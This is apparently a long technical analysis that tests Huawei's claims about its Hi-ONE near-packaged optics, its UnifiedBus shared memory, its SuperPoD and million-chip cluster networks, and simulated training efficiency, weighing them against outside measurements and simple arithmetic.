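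The 550 kW saving is 11.5 W per replaced module, or 134 W per NPU. Whether that is believable depends on how much power an ordinary module uses. The optical module maker GIGALIGHT (2026) lists two of its 800G types at under 16 W. At 16 W each, 48,000 modules would draw 768 kW. Subtracting Huawei's saving leaves 218 kW for the 5,500 Hi-ONE units, or about 40 W each. That is 5.5 pJ per bit, compared with 20 pJ per bit for an ordinary module at 16 W.

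The result depends heavily on the starting figure because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Bernadskiy and colleagues assume 16 pJ per bit for a conventional module, which is 12.8 W at 800 Gbit/s. With that figure, Hi-ONE would need only 1.6 pJ per bit, which is unlikely. With Kohli and Teissier's estimate of about 10 pJ per bit, the claim is impossible because the old modules would draw only 384 kW in total.

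Huawei's own percentage suggests the opposite. If 550 kW is 66% of the original power, each old module drew more than 17 W and Hi-ONE uses about 7 pJ per bit. Huawei may therefore have compared Hi-ONE with modules that used unusually high power, or counted savings elsewhere, such as in cooling. A figure of 5.5 to 7 pJ per bit is at least achievable with current technology. Marvell, an American chip company, specifies less than 5 pJ per bit for a 1.6 Tbit/s optical engine, including the laser.

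The saving depends more on the choice of baseline than on the exact efficiency. Linear pluggable modules that use 30 to 50% less than 16 W each would draw 384 to 538 kW in total, about 170 to 320 kW more than Hi-ONE. The saving would be smaller if Huawei hasn't already counted the work that moves from the DSP to the main chip. Kohli and Teissier put this extra load at about 1.5 pJ per bit for linear modules, or 58 kW across this machine. Hi-ONE's shorter tracks should reduce it.

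Even so, without some such improvement, optics would take a large share of the power in a machine this size. On the 16 W assumption, conventional modules would use 188 W per NPU, while Hi-ONE uses 53 W. Nvidia said in 2024 that pluggable optics would have added 20 kW to a 120 kW cabinet of 72 GPUs, or 278 W per GPU, and it stayed with copper. Huawei used pluggable optics in its 384-chip machine and accepted the higher power use.

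### What fewer parts do for reliability

Huawei claims that Hi-ONE is ten times as reliable, that the SuperPoD runs twice as long without a fault, and that the system is available 99.8% of the time. These figures can't have been measured on finished systems in use, because Huawei was still testing its Atlas 960 system at the launch.

If each Hi-ONE engine failed as often as a module, replacing 48,000 modules with 5,500 engines would cut optical faults by a factor of 8.7, close to Huawei's figure of ten. But an engine is larger and more complex than a module. The 5,500 engines have 198,000 lanes in total, while 48,000 modules with four 200 Gbit/s lanes each have 192,000, so the number of modulators and detectors hardly changes. The engines eliminate the modules' DSPs, casings and connectors.

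The tenfold improvement, if real, would halve the whole machine's fault rate only if optics had caused about 56% of all faults in the conventional design. Test results that Kohli and Teissier cite suggest a smaller share. Broadcom measured fewer than 66 permanent failures per billion hours for an 800 Gbit/s section of a co-packaged engine, and Meta found that links with co-packaged optics ran about five times as long between failures as links with pluggable optics. If a pluggable module therefore fails at five times Broadcom's upper limit, 48,000 of them would produce a failure about every 63 hours.

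Meta's Llama 3.1 training run used 16,000 GPUs, and its rate of stoppages, scaled down to 4,096 GPUs, works out to about one every 12 hours from all causes. At that rate, dead modules would account for a minority of the faults, so removing them all would not double the running time between stops. However, links also drop out briefly without any part failing, for instance because of dust in a connector, and these dropouts can stop a training run too. If they are common enough, Huawei's claim could hold, but the company would have to publish its fault counts by cause to settle the question.

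An availability of 99.8% means 17.5 hours of downtime a year. That is one fault about every three weeks if each repair takes an hour, or one every three and a half days if each takes ten minutes. If the time between faults has doubled and repairs take as long as before, the conventional design would have had an availability of 99.6%, or 35 hours of downtime a year.

The figure also applies to a single SuperPoD. A job on 100,000 chips needs 25 SuperPoDs, and if they fail independently, all 25 are up at once only 95% of the time. For the million-chip cluster, with 244 SuperPoDs, the figure would be 61%. A cluster that large needs spare machines, or software that can keep running when some machines are down.

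### Was Huawei first?

Huawei calls Hi-ONE the first NPO engine in mass production. Six days before the launch, TechNode's *Huawei showcases a 7.2Tbps near-package optics module for AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that, according to Huawei, the product was still in development and volume production would depend on suppliers and manufacturing. Telecompaper's *Huawei debuts 3.2 Tbps and 7.2 Tbps near-packaged optical transceivers* described the 7.2 Tbit/s part as a planned product, with live deployments of an earlier 3.2 Tbit/s version due later in the year. Huawei may have started a production line since then, but "mass-produced" seems to describe the near future.

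Huawei's claim to a "first" also depends on the word "near-packaged", because Broadcom was working on co-packaged switches years earlier. Electronic Design's *Broadcom’s First Switch with Co-Packaged Optics is Cloud-Bound* covered its plan to install the first, Humboldt, in a large cloud company's data centres, with a promised power saving of 30%. A later Broadcom design has run for more than a million device hours in tests with Meta without even a brief dropout. Nvidia also has a co-packaged line, Spectrum-X Photonics, and 林 advises judging Huawei's claim against both companies' products. Those products are switches for the network between machines, whereas Huawei is using optical engines inside the scale-up group, where each chip needs far more bandwidth.

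Several companies announced NPO parts before September 2026:

- Accelink, a Chinese maker also known as Guangxun, had a 3.2 Tbit/s engine with an external laser. By March it had finished testing it in a full system with a leading Chinese cloud provider, according to *Guangxun Technology's 3.2T NPO global launch leads the industry* (2026).
- Eoptolink, another Chinese firm, launched a 6.4 Tbit/s module with 32 lanes at the OFC trade fair, as *Eoptolink* (2026) reports.
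- Lightmatter expected to send out samples of its Passage L20 in late 2026. It sends light both ways through each fibre and so halves the number of fibres, according to *LightMatter's path to low-cost datacenter optics sidesteps the co-packaging dilemma* (2026).

Hi-ONE has the highest capacity of these, at 7.2 Tbit/s. Huawei's claim to have the only NPO product with a built-in light source is weaker, because NewPhotonics announced a 1.6 Tbit/s near-packaged transmitter with integrated lasers in January, according to *New Photonics Introduces Industry’s First 1.6T Laser-Integrated NPO Transmitter* (2026). NewPhotonics has since introduced a 6.4 Tbit/s engine that also has a built-in light source. Huawei could still be the first to mass-produce such a part, if its factories are now making it.

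### A common standard

So far, a replaceable engine can't be swapped for one from another supplier, which limits its value. Each maker chooses its own package, connectors and light source, and 陈 names this as a reason why costs remain high.

In May 2026 the Optical Internetworking Forum (OIF), an international industry body, started a project to standardise a 12.8 Tbit/s NPO module. Huawei had proposed it with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and other companies, and more than 40 firms support it. The standard should cover the module's dimensions, power supply, cooling, connectors and communication with other equipment. Huawei says that companies from the United States, Canada, China and Japan are taking part.

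In July, Huawei also joined China Mobile, Baidu and others in OPEN NPO, a separate agreement among more than 20 Chinese companies and research bodies on common specifications (Li, 2026, *Huawei joins China Mobile, Baidu to build China's first NPO optical interconnect*). Two sets of standards could split the market that Huawei says it wants to unite. Tencent Cloud, which expects to install NPO supernodes in the fourth quarter of 2026, has called for the Chinese and foreign standards to be merged, according to Webull.

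陈 expects the OIF's work to produce standards for 6.4 and 12.8 Tbit/s, which would be 32 and 64 lanes at 200 Gbit/s. Hi-ONE has 36 lanes, so it would match neither. Atlas 960E buyers will probably depend on Huawei for spare engines, whatever the OIF decides.

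## How the chips share memory, and how a million of them would be connected

Huawei's claim that thousands of chips work as one machine depends on the UnifiedBus protocol as well as fast optical links. Inside a SuperPoD, the protocol lets a chip read memory in another cabinet with a single instruction. Huawei plans to connect SuperPoDs to each other through a more ordinary switched network, which makes it much harder to defend the claim that they all form one computer.

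### Reading memory in another cabinet

Suppose an NPU needs 64 bytes from the HBM of another NPU ten metres away. In a conventional cluster the two chips belong to different servers, and neither has an address for the other's memory. The servers usually exchange data by RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which a network card fetches data from another server's memory without interrupting that server's processor. Before the first read, software on the remote server has to register the memory and send over a key and an address. Li (2026), in *OpenURMA*, breaks each read down into steps:

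1. The processor writes a request into a queue in its own server's memory and signals the network card over PCIe, the bus that connects a server's cards to its processor.
2. The card fetches the request over PCIe.
3. The card sends the request across the network, receives the data and writes it into memory over PCIe, along with a note that the job is done.
4. The processor, which has been checking for that note, finds it and reads the data.

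Li counts four PCIe crossings, which take about 1.5 of the roughly 2 microseconds. The network itself needs only about 0.2.

Unified memory addressing gives every NPU's HBM its own range in one common set of addresses. *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup on CloudMatrix384, the cloud version of Huawei's 384-chip machine. Software on the remote side exports a handle to a block of physical memory. Software on the reading side imports the handle, reserves a range of local addresses and maps that range to the remote block. On average this takes about a ninth as long as registering memory for RDMA.

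From then on, the NPU can read the data with an ordinary load instruction. The NPU's address tables show that the data is on another chip, so its UnifiedBus controller sends a request through the switches. The controller at the far end reads the HBM and returns the data. The request never waits in a queue in host memory, and no processor at the far end takes part.

Writing works the same way, but an ordinary write doesn't alert the receiving side that new data has arrived. Li, who worked on the early design of UnifiedBus, describes in *A Story of Unified Bus* (2025) a write operation that also posts a completion notice at the receiving end, with eight bytes of extra information. The sender then doesn't have to follow each large transfer with a separate message.

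### How close remote memory really is

In Li's simulation of two machines, a 64-byte read takes about 500 nanoseconds with UnifiedBus and 2,186 with RoCE, the version of RDMA that runs over Ethernet. Times measured on the 384-chip machine are longer. The table combines measurements by Hu and colleagues with those that a team from Nanjing University and Huawei reported in *UBEP* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

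| Where the data is | Delay (Liu and colleagues) | Delay (Hu and colleagues) | Bandwidth, one direction (Hu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other die in the same NPU | 218 ns | 200 ns | 210 GB/s |
| Another NPU, across one layer of switches | 929 ns | 700 ns | 170 GB/s |
| Another NPU, across two layers of switches | 2,500 ns | 2,100 ns | 150 GB/s |

The slowest reads take about as long as Li's simulated RoCE read. The comparison is unfair to UnifiedBus because the 384-chip machine uses older hardware, and because Li simulated only two machines, while RoCE would also need extra time to cross two layers of switches. Still, 500 nanoseconds seems to be the delay from the protocol alone, and a large machine can add three or four times as much.

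Liao claims a round trip of around 100 nanoseconds, which can only apply to chips that are close together. Light in fibre takes 100 nanoseconds to reach a cabinet ten metres away and return, without counting any delay from the switches and memory. Liao gives ten metres as the scale of a SuperPoD.

Distance reduces bandwidth less than it increases delay. But even 150 GB/s is only about a tenth of the 1.6 TB/s at which each die of an Ascend 910C reads its own HBM. Liao puts the links of the newer chips at about 8 Tbit/s, or 1 TB/s, which would be a quarter of the 950DT's specified memory speed. The speed of remote memory is getting closer to that of local memory, but programs still have to keep the data each chip uses most in that chip's own memory.

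The delay also takes up some of the chip's computing capacity. Each read takes 2.1 microseconds, so keeping a 150 GB/s link full requires about 315 KB in transit at any moment, and a die has to issue hundreds of reads without waiting for earlier ones to finish. Hu and colleagues found that reaching 95% of peak bandwidth took 24 of the 48 vector cores on a die, which could not compute while they were copying. Their software therefore passes some of the copying to a separate engine on the chip.

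The method of addressing hardly matters for large transfers. In Li's simulations, UnifiedBus and RoCE perform within about 5% of each other once a transfer reaches 16 to 64 KB. Shared memory helps most with small, frequent exchanges, such as signals that a chip's data is ready, or single tokens sent to an expert.

### Peers instead of a host

In a conventional server, the host CPU starts data transfers, and the accelerators, drives and network cards respond. Liao calls this the master–slave pattern and argues that the CPU becomes a bottleneck as the machine grows. UnifiedBus gives CPUs, NPUs, memory, storage and network cards the same kind of connection, and any device can start a transfer. For example, an NPU can read memory attached to a CPU in another cabinet without going through its own host.

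A conventional cluster uses several protocols, usually PCIe between a CPU and its cards, NVLink between Nvidia GPUs, and InfiniBand or RoCE between servers. Data has to change format when it passes from one protocol to another. The design in *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them all with UnifiedBus lanes. Each NPU has 72 lanes and each CPU has 32, and designers can decide how many to use for each purpose. The 384-chip machine, however, still had three separate networks, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025).

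Removing PCIe from the path depends on changing how the hardware tracks connections. RoCE stores a record for every pair of local program and remote endpoint. With 1,024 of each and 512 bytes per record, that comes to 537 MB, far more than the fast memory on a network card can hold. UnifiedBus keeps one list of local programs and another of remote machines, so the two numbers add instead of multiplying. Li's version needs about 110 KB for the same job, which is small enough for the controller to sit on the same chip as the processor.

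The equality applies mainly to moving data. A person or program still has to allocate memory and start jobs, and in Huawei's *UnifiedBus (UB) Service Core Software Architecture Reference Design* (2025), the management software automatically selects a primary node. On the 384-chip machine, host software also normally starts the NPU's copying engine, although Hu and colleagues found a way for the NPU to start it.

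### Boards, cabinets and switches

The UB-Mesh design puts eight boards of eight NPUs in each cabinet. Each NPU connects directly to the seven others on its board and to the seven in the same position on the other boards, so any two of the 64 are at most two links apart. Each cabinet also has a 65th NPU as a spare. Sixteen cabinets, connected to one another in a similar pattern, form a pod of 1,024 NPUs, and large switches join the pods into a SuperPoD of up to about 8,000.

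The cabinet, pod and SuperPoD in the paper are the same sizes as the Atlas 950's compute cabinet, the version on display and the full design, respectively. If the product follows the paper, Huawei exhibited exactly one pod. That would be a natural size to exhibit, because a single pod doesn't need the large switches.

The mesh needs fewer optical parts as well as fewer switches. Liao and colleagues estimated that 94% of its cables would be electrical. The 960E relies much more on optics between cabinets and uses orthogonal boards inside them. If every compute board crosses every switch board, eight of each need 64 connectors, and data can travel between any two compute boards through a single switch board.

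The wiring determines how many chips can share a single layer of switches. In UALink, a rival standard, every accelerator connects to every switch, so a group can't have more accelerators than a switch has ports. The standard allows up to 1,024 accelerators, according to *Analyzing Reverse Address Translation Overheads in Multi-GPU Scale-Up Pods* (2026). Liao's rule of multiplying the switch's ports by the chip's ports allows more chips, because two chips need only one switch in common.

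If each chip has two ports and each switch has 512, connecting every chip to the same two switches allows a group of 512 chips. Three switches can connect 768 chips, divided into three sets of 256, if each switch connects a different pair of sets. Any two chips can then reach each other through one switch, but chips in different sets share one switch instead of two, so only half of their bandwidth is available for direct traffic between them. Liao's product of the two port counts, 1,024 in this example, is an upper limit that real wiring may not reach.

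### Connecting SuperPoDs: the 512,000-chip network

Huawei plans to connect SuperPoDs through a standard type of data-centre network. 杨 (2026), in *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术*, reports that customers can connect 960E SuperPoDs with either a UnifiedBus network or RoCE. A two-tier Clos network with four planes can connect up to 512,000 NPUs, and a "multi-rail" topology raises the maximum to a million.

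Charles Clos, an engineer at Bell Labs, described this kind of network for telephone exchanges in 1953. In the two-tier version, each lower switch has *k* ports. Half of them connect to NPUs, and the other half connect to *k*/2 different upper switches. Each upper switch also has *k* ports, so it can connect to *k* lower switches. The network can therefore hold

N = k × k/2 = k²/2

NPUs, and half of them can send data to the other half at full speed.

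Connecting 512,000 NPUs with two tiers of switches requires about 1,012 ports per switch. The designers probably assumed 1,024, which gives 524,288 NPUs, or 128 SuperPoDs of 4,096. The largest switch in the UB-Mesh paper has 512 lanes, so with one lane per port, two tiers would connect 131,072 NPUs. Even if engineers gave nearly all of the lower switches' ports to NPUs and accepted congestion on the links to the upper tier, the limit would be about 262,000. Huawei's plan therefore needs switches with about twice as many ports as the one in the paper, or large switches built from several smaller ones.

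The four planes are separate copies of the network. Each NPU has a port on every plane and divides its traffic among them, so if one plane fails, the NPU loses a quarter of its bandwidth but stays connected.

Planes also allow a larger network, because they let engineers use slower ports and fit more of them on each switch. A 102.4 Tbit/s switch can have 128 ports of 800 Gbit/s, enough for a two-tier network of 8,192 NPUs. If each NPU instead has four ports of 200 Gbit/s, the same switch can have 512 ports and the network can hold 131,072 NPUs. A switch with 1,024 ports of 200 Gbit/s would need a capacity of 204.8 Tbit/s. At 100 Gbit/s per port, 102.4 Tbit/s would be enough, but each NPU would have only 400 Gbit/s across all four planes. 杨 doesn't give the port speed, so it is unclear how much bandwidth each chip would have in a network at the 512,000 limit.

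### From 512,000 to a million

A rail connects the accelerators that have the same position in each machine. According to AMD's *1024 8192 GPU Reference Cluster Design*, traffic within a rail takes a shorter path than traffic between rails, which has to pass through the upper switches or the fast links inside a machine.

The simplest arrangement that fits Huawei's numbers is two rails, each a complete network for 512,000 NPUs. Half of the NPUs in every SuperPoD would use one rail and half the other. To send data to an NPU on the other rail in another SuperPoD, an NPU would first pass it over UnifiedBus to a neighbour on that rail. Two rails would connect 1,024,000 NPUs, or 250 SuperPoDs, which is close to the 244 needed for about a million NPUs.

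If Huawei does it this way, a million chips isn't a hard limit, because four rails would connect two million. But the links inside each SuperPoD would have to carry more traffic between rails. If chips sent data to random destinations, half of the traffic would have to change rails with two rails, and three-quarters with four. Other limits may come first. Liao told journalists that the memory needs of large models and the power supply of a single campus determined the size of the 256,000-chip cluster Huawei is now deploying, according to Media OutReach Newswire.

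Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* lists the million-chip cluster in the 2025 roadmap at 2,000 EFLOPS in FP8 and 4,000 EFLOPS in FP4. These figures are the speed of one chip multiplied by a million.

The network between SuperPoDs can be much slower than the one inside them if the software divides the work well. Liao and colleagues analysed the traffic from training a model with two trillion parameters. About 97% came from splitting layers and long texts across chips, and only 1.3% from averaging corrections between copies of the model. If the links between SuperPoDs were eight times slower than those inside, roughly the gap Liu and colleagues give between conventional networks and the 384-chip machine, sending only the averaging traffic over them would make the total transfer time about 9% longer. Sending the layer and text traffic over them would make it nearly eight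 times as long. A million-chip cluster therefore suits training runs in which each copy of the model fits in one SuperPoD or a few.

### Peerium and Nested BSP

Peerium is Huawei's name for the whole scheme, which combines nested parallelism, unified memory addressing and peer connections. Liao's paper sets out the theory without using the name. It starts from bulk synchronous parallel (BSP), a model for programming many processors at once that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 1990. A BSP program runs in "supersteps":

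1. Every processor computes with the data in its own memory.
2. The processors send one another the data they will need next.
3. They all wait at a barrier until every processor has finished and all the data has arrived.

This makes programs easier to reason about, because nobody has to consider every possible order in which messages might arrive. It also gives a simple estimate of the running time. One superstep takes

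T = w + gh + l

where *w* is the time of the slowest computation, *h* is the largest amount of data any processor sends or receives, *g* is the time to move one unit of data, and *l* is the cost of the barrier.

Liao objects that a single *g* and a single *l* can't describe a machine in which some chips share a board and others are in different halls. In Nested BSP, each unit's computation at the outer layer is itself a BSP program run by a smaller group of processors, and this nesting continues down to the cores of a single chip. Each layer has its own *g* and *l*. Groups that frequently exchange data stay small and close together, and the whole machine rarely synchronises.

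The UB-Mesh traffic figures show why this matters. They list 4,992 exchanges for one way of splitting layers and only 64 for averaging between copies of the model. Liao says a barrier across more than 8,000 nodes takes under 10 microseconds. If every exchange needed a 10-microsecond barrier, the barriers would take 51 milliseconds in total. If the layer exchanges needed only local barriers of, say, 1 microsecond, the total would be less than 6 milliseconds.

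Engineers already divide training this way, as Liao acknowledges, but they lay out the groups by hand and track them in configuration files. Valiant had also already proposed a nested version of BSP, Multi-BSP, in 2008, with separate performance parameters for each level. Liao adds the rule that units at every layer are peers, and matches the hardware's layers to the program's. PyPTO, Huawei's open-source programming system, should then let one program describe all the layers.

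In a press release carried by Media OutReach Newswire, Huawei claims that Peerium "breaks through the Turing paradigm". It doesn't in the usual sense of the term, because a million processors can't compute anything that a single processor couldn't compute with enough time and memory. Liao describes the hardware more modestly, as "a continuation of von Neumann's idea, not a break from it".

Work on Huawei's own 384-chip system raises a doubt about BSP. Nested BSP shrinks many barriers, but Liu and colleagues sped up the exchange that sends tokens to experts by removing the global barriers. Data moved so fast in this exchange that waiting at barriers became a major source of delay, and explicit synchronisation could take about 15% of the running time. The team put the "ready" signal into the data itself, so that each small task could start when its own data arrived. This cut the time for the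 exchange by up to 52.4%.

### What "strong scaling" promises

Huawei says Peerium achieves "strong scaling to the million-processor level". Strong scaling means a job of fixed size gets faster in proportion to the number of processors. Weak scaling is easier, because the job grows with the machine and only has to take the same time as before.

Amdahl's law shows how demanding strong scaling is. If a fraction *f* of a job can't run in parallel, *N* processors speed it up by a factor of

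1 / (f + (1 − f)/N)

For a million processors to reach even half of their ideal speed, *f* can be no more than about one millionth.

Batch size also limits how much training can gain from more chips. Each training step processes a batch of text, and beyond a certain size, larger batches bring little extra benefit. A batch of 16 million tokens gives each chip 1,000 tokens in a cluster of 16,000 chips, but only 16 in a cluster of a million. Each chip then spends less time computing, while the barriers take at least as long as before. Liao gives no measured speed-ups for a cluster of any size, and Huawei's main evidence for very large clusters is a simulation of 100,000 chips.

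### Is it one computer?

Liao calls the 256,000-chip cluster "one machine", not a network of separate machines. Huawei's 2025 definition of a single machine extended only to the SuperPoD, and its UnifiedBus 2.0 protocol had the same division. Huawei designed the protocol for more than 10,000 NPUs in a SuperPoD and a million in a SuperCluster, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*.

| What an ordinary computer offers | One SuperPoD | Many SuperPoDs |
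|---|---|---|
| Any processor can load from any memory address | yes | not over RoCE; possible in principle over UnifiedBus |
| Similar delay to all of the memory | no, about a tenfold range on the 384-chip machine | no, and the range is wider |
| Hardware keeps cached copies up to date | no, software has to help | no |
| Fast barrier across all processors | under 10 microseconds, according to Liao | no figure from Liao |
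| A single operating system | no, shared services on top of separate Linux systems | no |

Direct access to memory is the strongest argument for calling a SuperPoD one computer. Huawei's software design defines its memory-sharing service within a SuperPoD. Li's essay describes the broader aim of using the same memory operations inside and between SuperPoDs, but distance would limit their use. Light takes 10 microseconds to make a round trip through a kilometre of fibre, long enough for an Ascend 960 to do 20 billion FP8 operations at its specified speed.

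In an ordinary multi-core computer, when one core changes a value, the hardware makes sure no other core keeps using an old cached copy. According to Li, UnifiedBus doesn't do this for load and store instructions, and programs have to specify when the order of operations matters, but Liao writes that the hardware handles consistency. Both can be right if Liao means a narrower guarantee, such as the one Liu and colleagues rely on, that a 512-byte write arrives whole.

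Leaving out the full guarantee was probably sensible. In Li's simulation of a system that does keep copies up to date, changing a value shared by 128 processors takes about 15 microseconds, compared with 0.5 for a write over UnifiedBus.

The university researchers who measured the 384-chip machine wrote their papers with Huawei engineers, so they are not fully independent, but they are still more cautious than Liao. Liu and colleagues describe "a mismatch between logical abstraction and physical reality". They found that software that treats all memory as equally close leaves fast cores waiting for slow ones. Hu and colleagues found the same problem and divided the work according to distance.

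Liao also limits the claim to programs that can split their problem into smaller copies of itself that exchange little data. AI training and many physical simulations can do this easily. Very large sorts can do it only partly, and searches through irregular networks of links mostly cannot. Liao advises running programs that can't be split this way inside one SuperPoD, so for them a million-chip cluster would be 244 separate computers.

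## What calculation and simulation say about making up for weaker chips

Using more chips to make up for weaker ones works only if each extra chip adds enough useful work. In Huawei's simulation, large SuperPoDs nearly triple the output of a 100,000-chip cluster, and an outside simulation shows a similar gain. Both compare against clusters of 8-chip servers, which would have to perform very badly at that scale for the gains to be that large. The outside simulation gets its gain with groups of only 64 chips.

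### The arithmetic

A cluster's useful output is

useful output = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × MFU

Huawei can make up for slower chips by adding more in proportion to the speed gap only if its cluster has the same MFU (the share of peak computing speed that goes to useful work) as its rival's. If Huawei's chips are a third as fast, it needs three times as many to match the rival's useful output when both clusters run at an MFU of 40%. It needs four times as many if its MFU drops to 30% while the rival's stays at 40%.

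Huawei's 384-chip machine makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models* (Tan, 2025) puts its peak at 300 PFLOPS and that of Nvidia's 72-GPU cabinet at 180. An Ascend 910C therefore has about 31% of the peak speed of one of those GPUs, so about 230 would match the cabinet, and Huawei used 384. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calls the trade-off simple, since having five times as many chips more than makes up for the weakness of each one. The surplus leaves room for losses, because the machine stays ahead as long as its MFU is more than 60% of the cabinet's.

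Whether the MFU drops depends largely on the links. Suppose several chips share one layer of the network and add up their partial results. By the formula that Shou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *InfinitePOD*, use, the traffic per chip is proportional to

2bsh × (n − 1)/n

where *n* is the number of chips sharing the layer, *b* the number of texts in the batch, *s* their length and *h* the number of values that represent each token. Going from 8 chips to 16 halves each chip's arithmetic but raises its traffic by 7%. If the 16 chips are half as fast, the arithmetic takes as long as it did on the 8 fast ones. The communication takes only slightly longer, provided each weak chip has links as fast as a strong chip's, so the MFU barely changes.

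Chips with 1/x of the speed can keep up with faster ones if the fast group is x times as large and every chip still has full-speed links, but this requires about x times as much network. This is a more specific argument for SuperPoDs than Xu's point that AI computing is parallel.

Using more chips also means more failures. At the rate of stoppages in Meta's Llama 3.1 run, a job on 50,000 chips would stop about once an hour, and a job on 100,000 chips every half hour. Liao and colleagues estimate that Huawei's monitoring tools can locate a network fault within 10 minutes and start moving the work within another 3. If every stoppage lasted 13 minutes, the smaller cluster would be running 82% of the time and the larger one 70%. Replacing 50,000 full-speed chips with 100,000 half-speed ones would then reduce output by about 15%, before any loss from communication. This assumes that weak chips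 fail as often as strong ones and that every fault stops the whole job, so better recovery software would reduce the loss.

### Why expert routing is hard on the network

Liao compares the ways of splitting a model by how often the chips must synchronise. Copies of the model average their corrections once per training step, so they can be in different halls. Chips that hold successive layers also tolerate delay well. Chips that share a single layer have to exchange data many times within it and need to be close together, although what each chip sends and where is set in advance.

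Expert routing is less predictable because the model picks the experts for each token only as it runs. Nearly every chip in the group then sends tokens to many others at the same moment, so the traffic comes in bursts. The layer can't finish until the busiest expert has processed all its tokens.

Expert routing accounts for only 1.5% of the traffic in Liao and colleagues' analysis of a 2-trillion-parameter model. But Bernadskiy and colleagues cite research in which it took 47% of the time for a forward pass (running a batch through the network once, without computing corrections), even with 7.2 Tbit/s links. The figures come from different models, and the work was probably divided differently too, so both can be right. Still, a small share of the traffic doesn't necessarily take a small share of the time.

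Uneven demand for experts adds a loss that faster links can't remove. Shou and colleagues simulated a model with 1.1 trillion parameters and found an MFU of 31.5% with perfectly even routing, but 28.8% when the imbalance reached 30%. Splitting every expert equally across the chips gave 31.2%, because every chip then had the same amount of work.

Faster links speed up training a great deal up to a point, but hardly at all beyond it. *Cross-Layer Analysis of Thermal Tuning Stalls in Wafer-Scale Optical Interconnects* (2026) models the training of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, with groups of experts spread over two wafers of GPUs. With a single 200 GB/s link between the wafers, a training step takes 1,955 milliseconds, 2.3 times as long as on an ideal network. Giving every GPU its own 800 GB/s port cuts the step to 865 milliseconds, within 3% of the ideal. Raising the ideal network's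 bandwidth from 1.5 to 2.3 TB/s per GPU changes the step time by less than 0.3%.

### Huawei's simulation of 100,000 chips

Wang's figure for the benefit of SuperPoDs comes from a simulation by Huawei's Markov Lab. In the simulation, a 100,000-chip cluster built from SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips has a much higher MFU than one built from 8-chip servers. The Chinese wording in 杨's report could mean either 2.75 times the MFU or an increase of 275%. 陈 writes that the MFU reaches 2.75 times that of the server-based cluster, the lower of the two readings.

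Huawei's other figures for conventional clusters are that communication takes more than 40% of the training time and that the MFU is often below 30%. Taken at face value, 40% and 30% can't produce a gain of 2.75. If communication takes exactly 40% of the time and a SuperPoD eliminates all of it, the same work takes 60% as long, a gain of

1 / (1 − 0.4) = 1.67

A 2.75-fold gain would cut running time by 64% (1 − 1/2.75) and lift a baseline MFU of 30% to more than 80%. That is far above both the 52% that Shou and colleagues simulated for just 1,024 GPUs and the 44% that the cloud provider ctyun measured on 1,152 older Ascend chips.

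| MFU with 8-chip servers | MFU with SuperPoDs, if 2.75 times as high |
|---|---|
| 30% | 82.5% |
| 20% | 55% |
| 15% | 41% |
| 10% | 27.5% |

The baseline is therefore probably between 10 and 20%, which is consistent with "below 30%" but lower than most people would guess from that phrase. If the chips run at half their peak whenever they have work to do, a 15% baseline means they spend 70% of the time communicating or waiting.

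Much of that could be waiting. Suppose 131,072 chips train a model that is divided into 16 successive stages, with a batch of 2,048 texts. If 8 chips share each layer, every copy of the model takes up 128 chips. There are then 1,024 copies, and each gets only two texts per step. The first stage finishes its two texts quickly and has nothing more to do while they pass through the other 15. In the simplest schedule, with *p* stages and *m* texts, each chip is idle for

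(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

of the time, which comes to 15/17, or 88%. If 64 chips share each layer, there are 128 copies with 16 texts each, and the idle share falls to 15/31, or 48%. Better schedules reduce both numbers. A larger group can therefore save time in ways that have little to do with faster communication, and the gain can exceed 1.67.

Huawei doesn't seem to have published the method. The accounts by 杨, 陈 and 林 don't name the simulated model, the number format or the batch size, and Liao's paper on the architecture contains no MFU simulation. 林 points out that no third party has verified the result. It would be especially useful to know whether Huawei's engineers looked for the best way to divide the work among the 8-chip servers, because a poor division would inflate the gain.

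### An outside simulation with a similar answer

Shou and colleagues work at Peking University, the AI company StepFun and the optics company Lightelligence. They simulated training Llama 3.1 405B, which uses every parameter for every token, and varied how many GPUs share a layer. One simulation allowed at most 8, as in an ordinary server, and the other allowed whatever number worked best.

| GPUs in the cluster | Best group size | MFU with groups of up to 8 | MFU with the best group size | Ratio |
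|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 16 | 52.2% | 52.4% | 1.00 |
| 8,192 | 32 | 35.1% | 42.5% | 1.21 |
| 16,384 | 32 | 25.8% | 37.6% | 1.45 |
| 32,768 | 32 | 16.9% | 30.9% | 1.83 |
| 65,536 | 64 | 10.0% | 24.9% | 2.50 |
| 131,072 | 64 | 5.5% | 18.5% | 3.37 |

Interpolating to 100,000 GPUs gives an MFU of roughly 7% for the servers and 21% for the larger groups, a ratio of about 3. So Huawei's 2.75 is believable for a cluster this size, if the servers really perform this badly.

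In the same table, doubling the number of GPUs from 65,536 to 131,072 raises useful output by only 10% with groups of 8, and by 49% with groups of 64. Buying more ordinary servers, which have the smaller groups, is therefore close to pointless at this scale. Larger groups make adding chips useful, but output still falls well short of doubling. Half-speed chips would probably lose less than this, because they spend longer on arithmetic and so a smaller share of their time on communication.

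The simulation may understate how well real servers perform. Meta reported an MFU of about 40% when it trained this model on 16,000 GPUs in 8-GPU servers, while the simulation gives 25.8%. The team was also proposing its own network for large groups, so it had little incentive to choose assumptions that favored small ones.

The more awkward result for Huawei is that the best group never has more than 64 GPUs, even in the largest cluster. For this model, a cabinet of 72 GPUs would provide the entire gain. By the rule above, chips a third as fast would need groups about three times as large, or roughly 200 chips, which is still a twentieth of a 960E. Huawei's comparison with 8-chip servers makes sense for a customer who owns such servers, but it is little help in judging how a SuperPoD compares with Nvidia's current machines.

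### What the largest groups are for

The case for thousands of chips in one group rests mainly on mixture-of-experts models and very long texts. Bernadskiy and colleagues modelled the training of mixture-of-experts models with more than a trillion parameters and found that it ran 2.7 times as fast when the capability of the fast group rose eightfold. That increase combines more GPUs with more bandwidth for each, so the result doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from the group's size alone. Bernadskiy and colleagues also work for a company that sells the optics.

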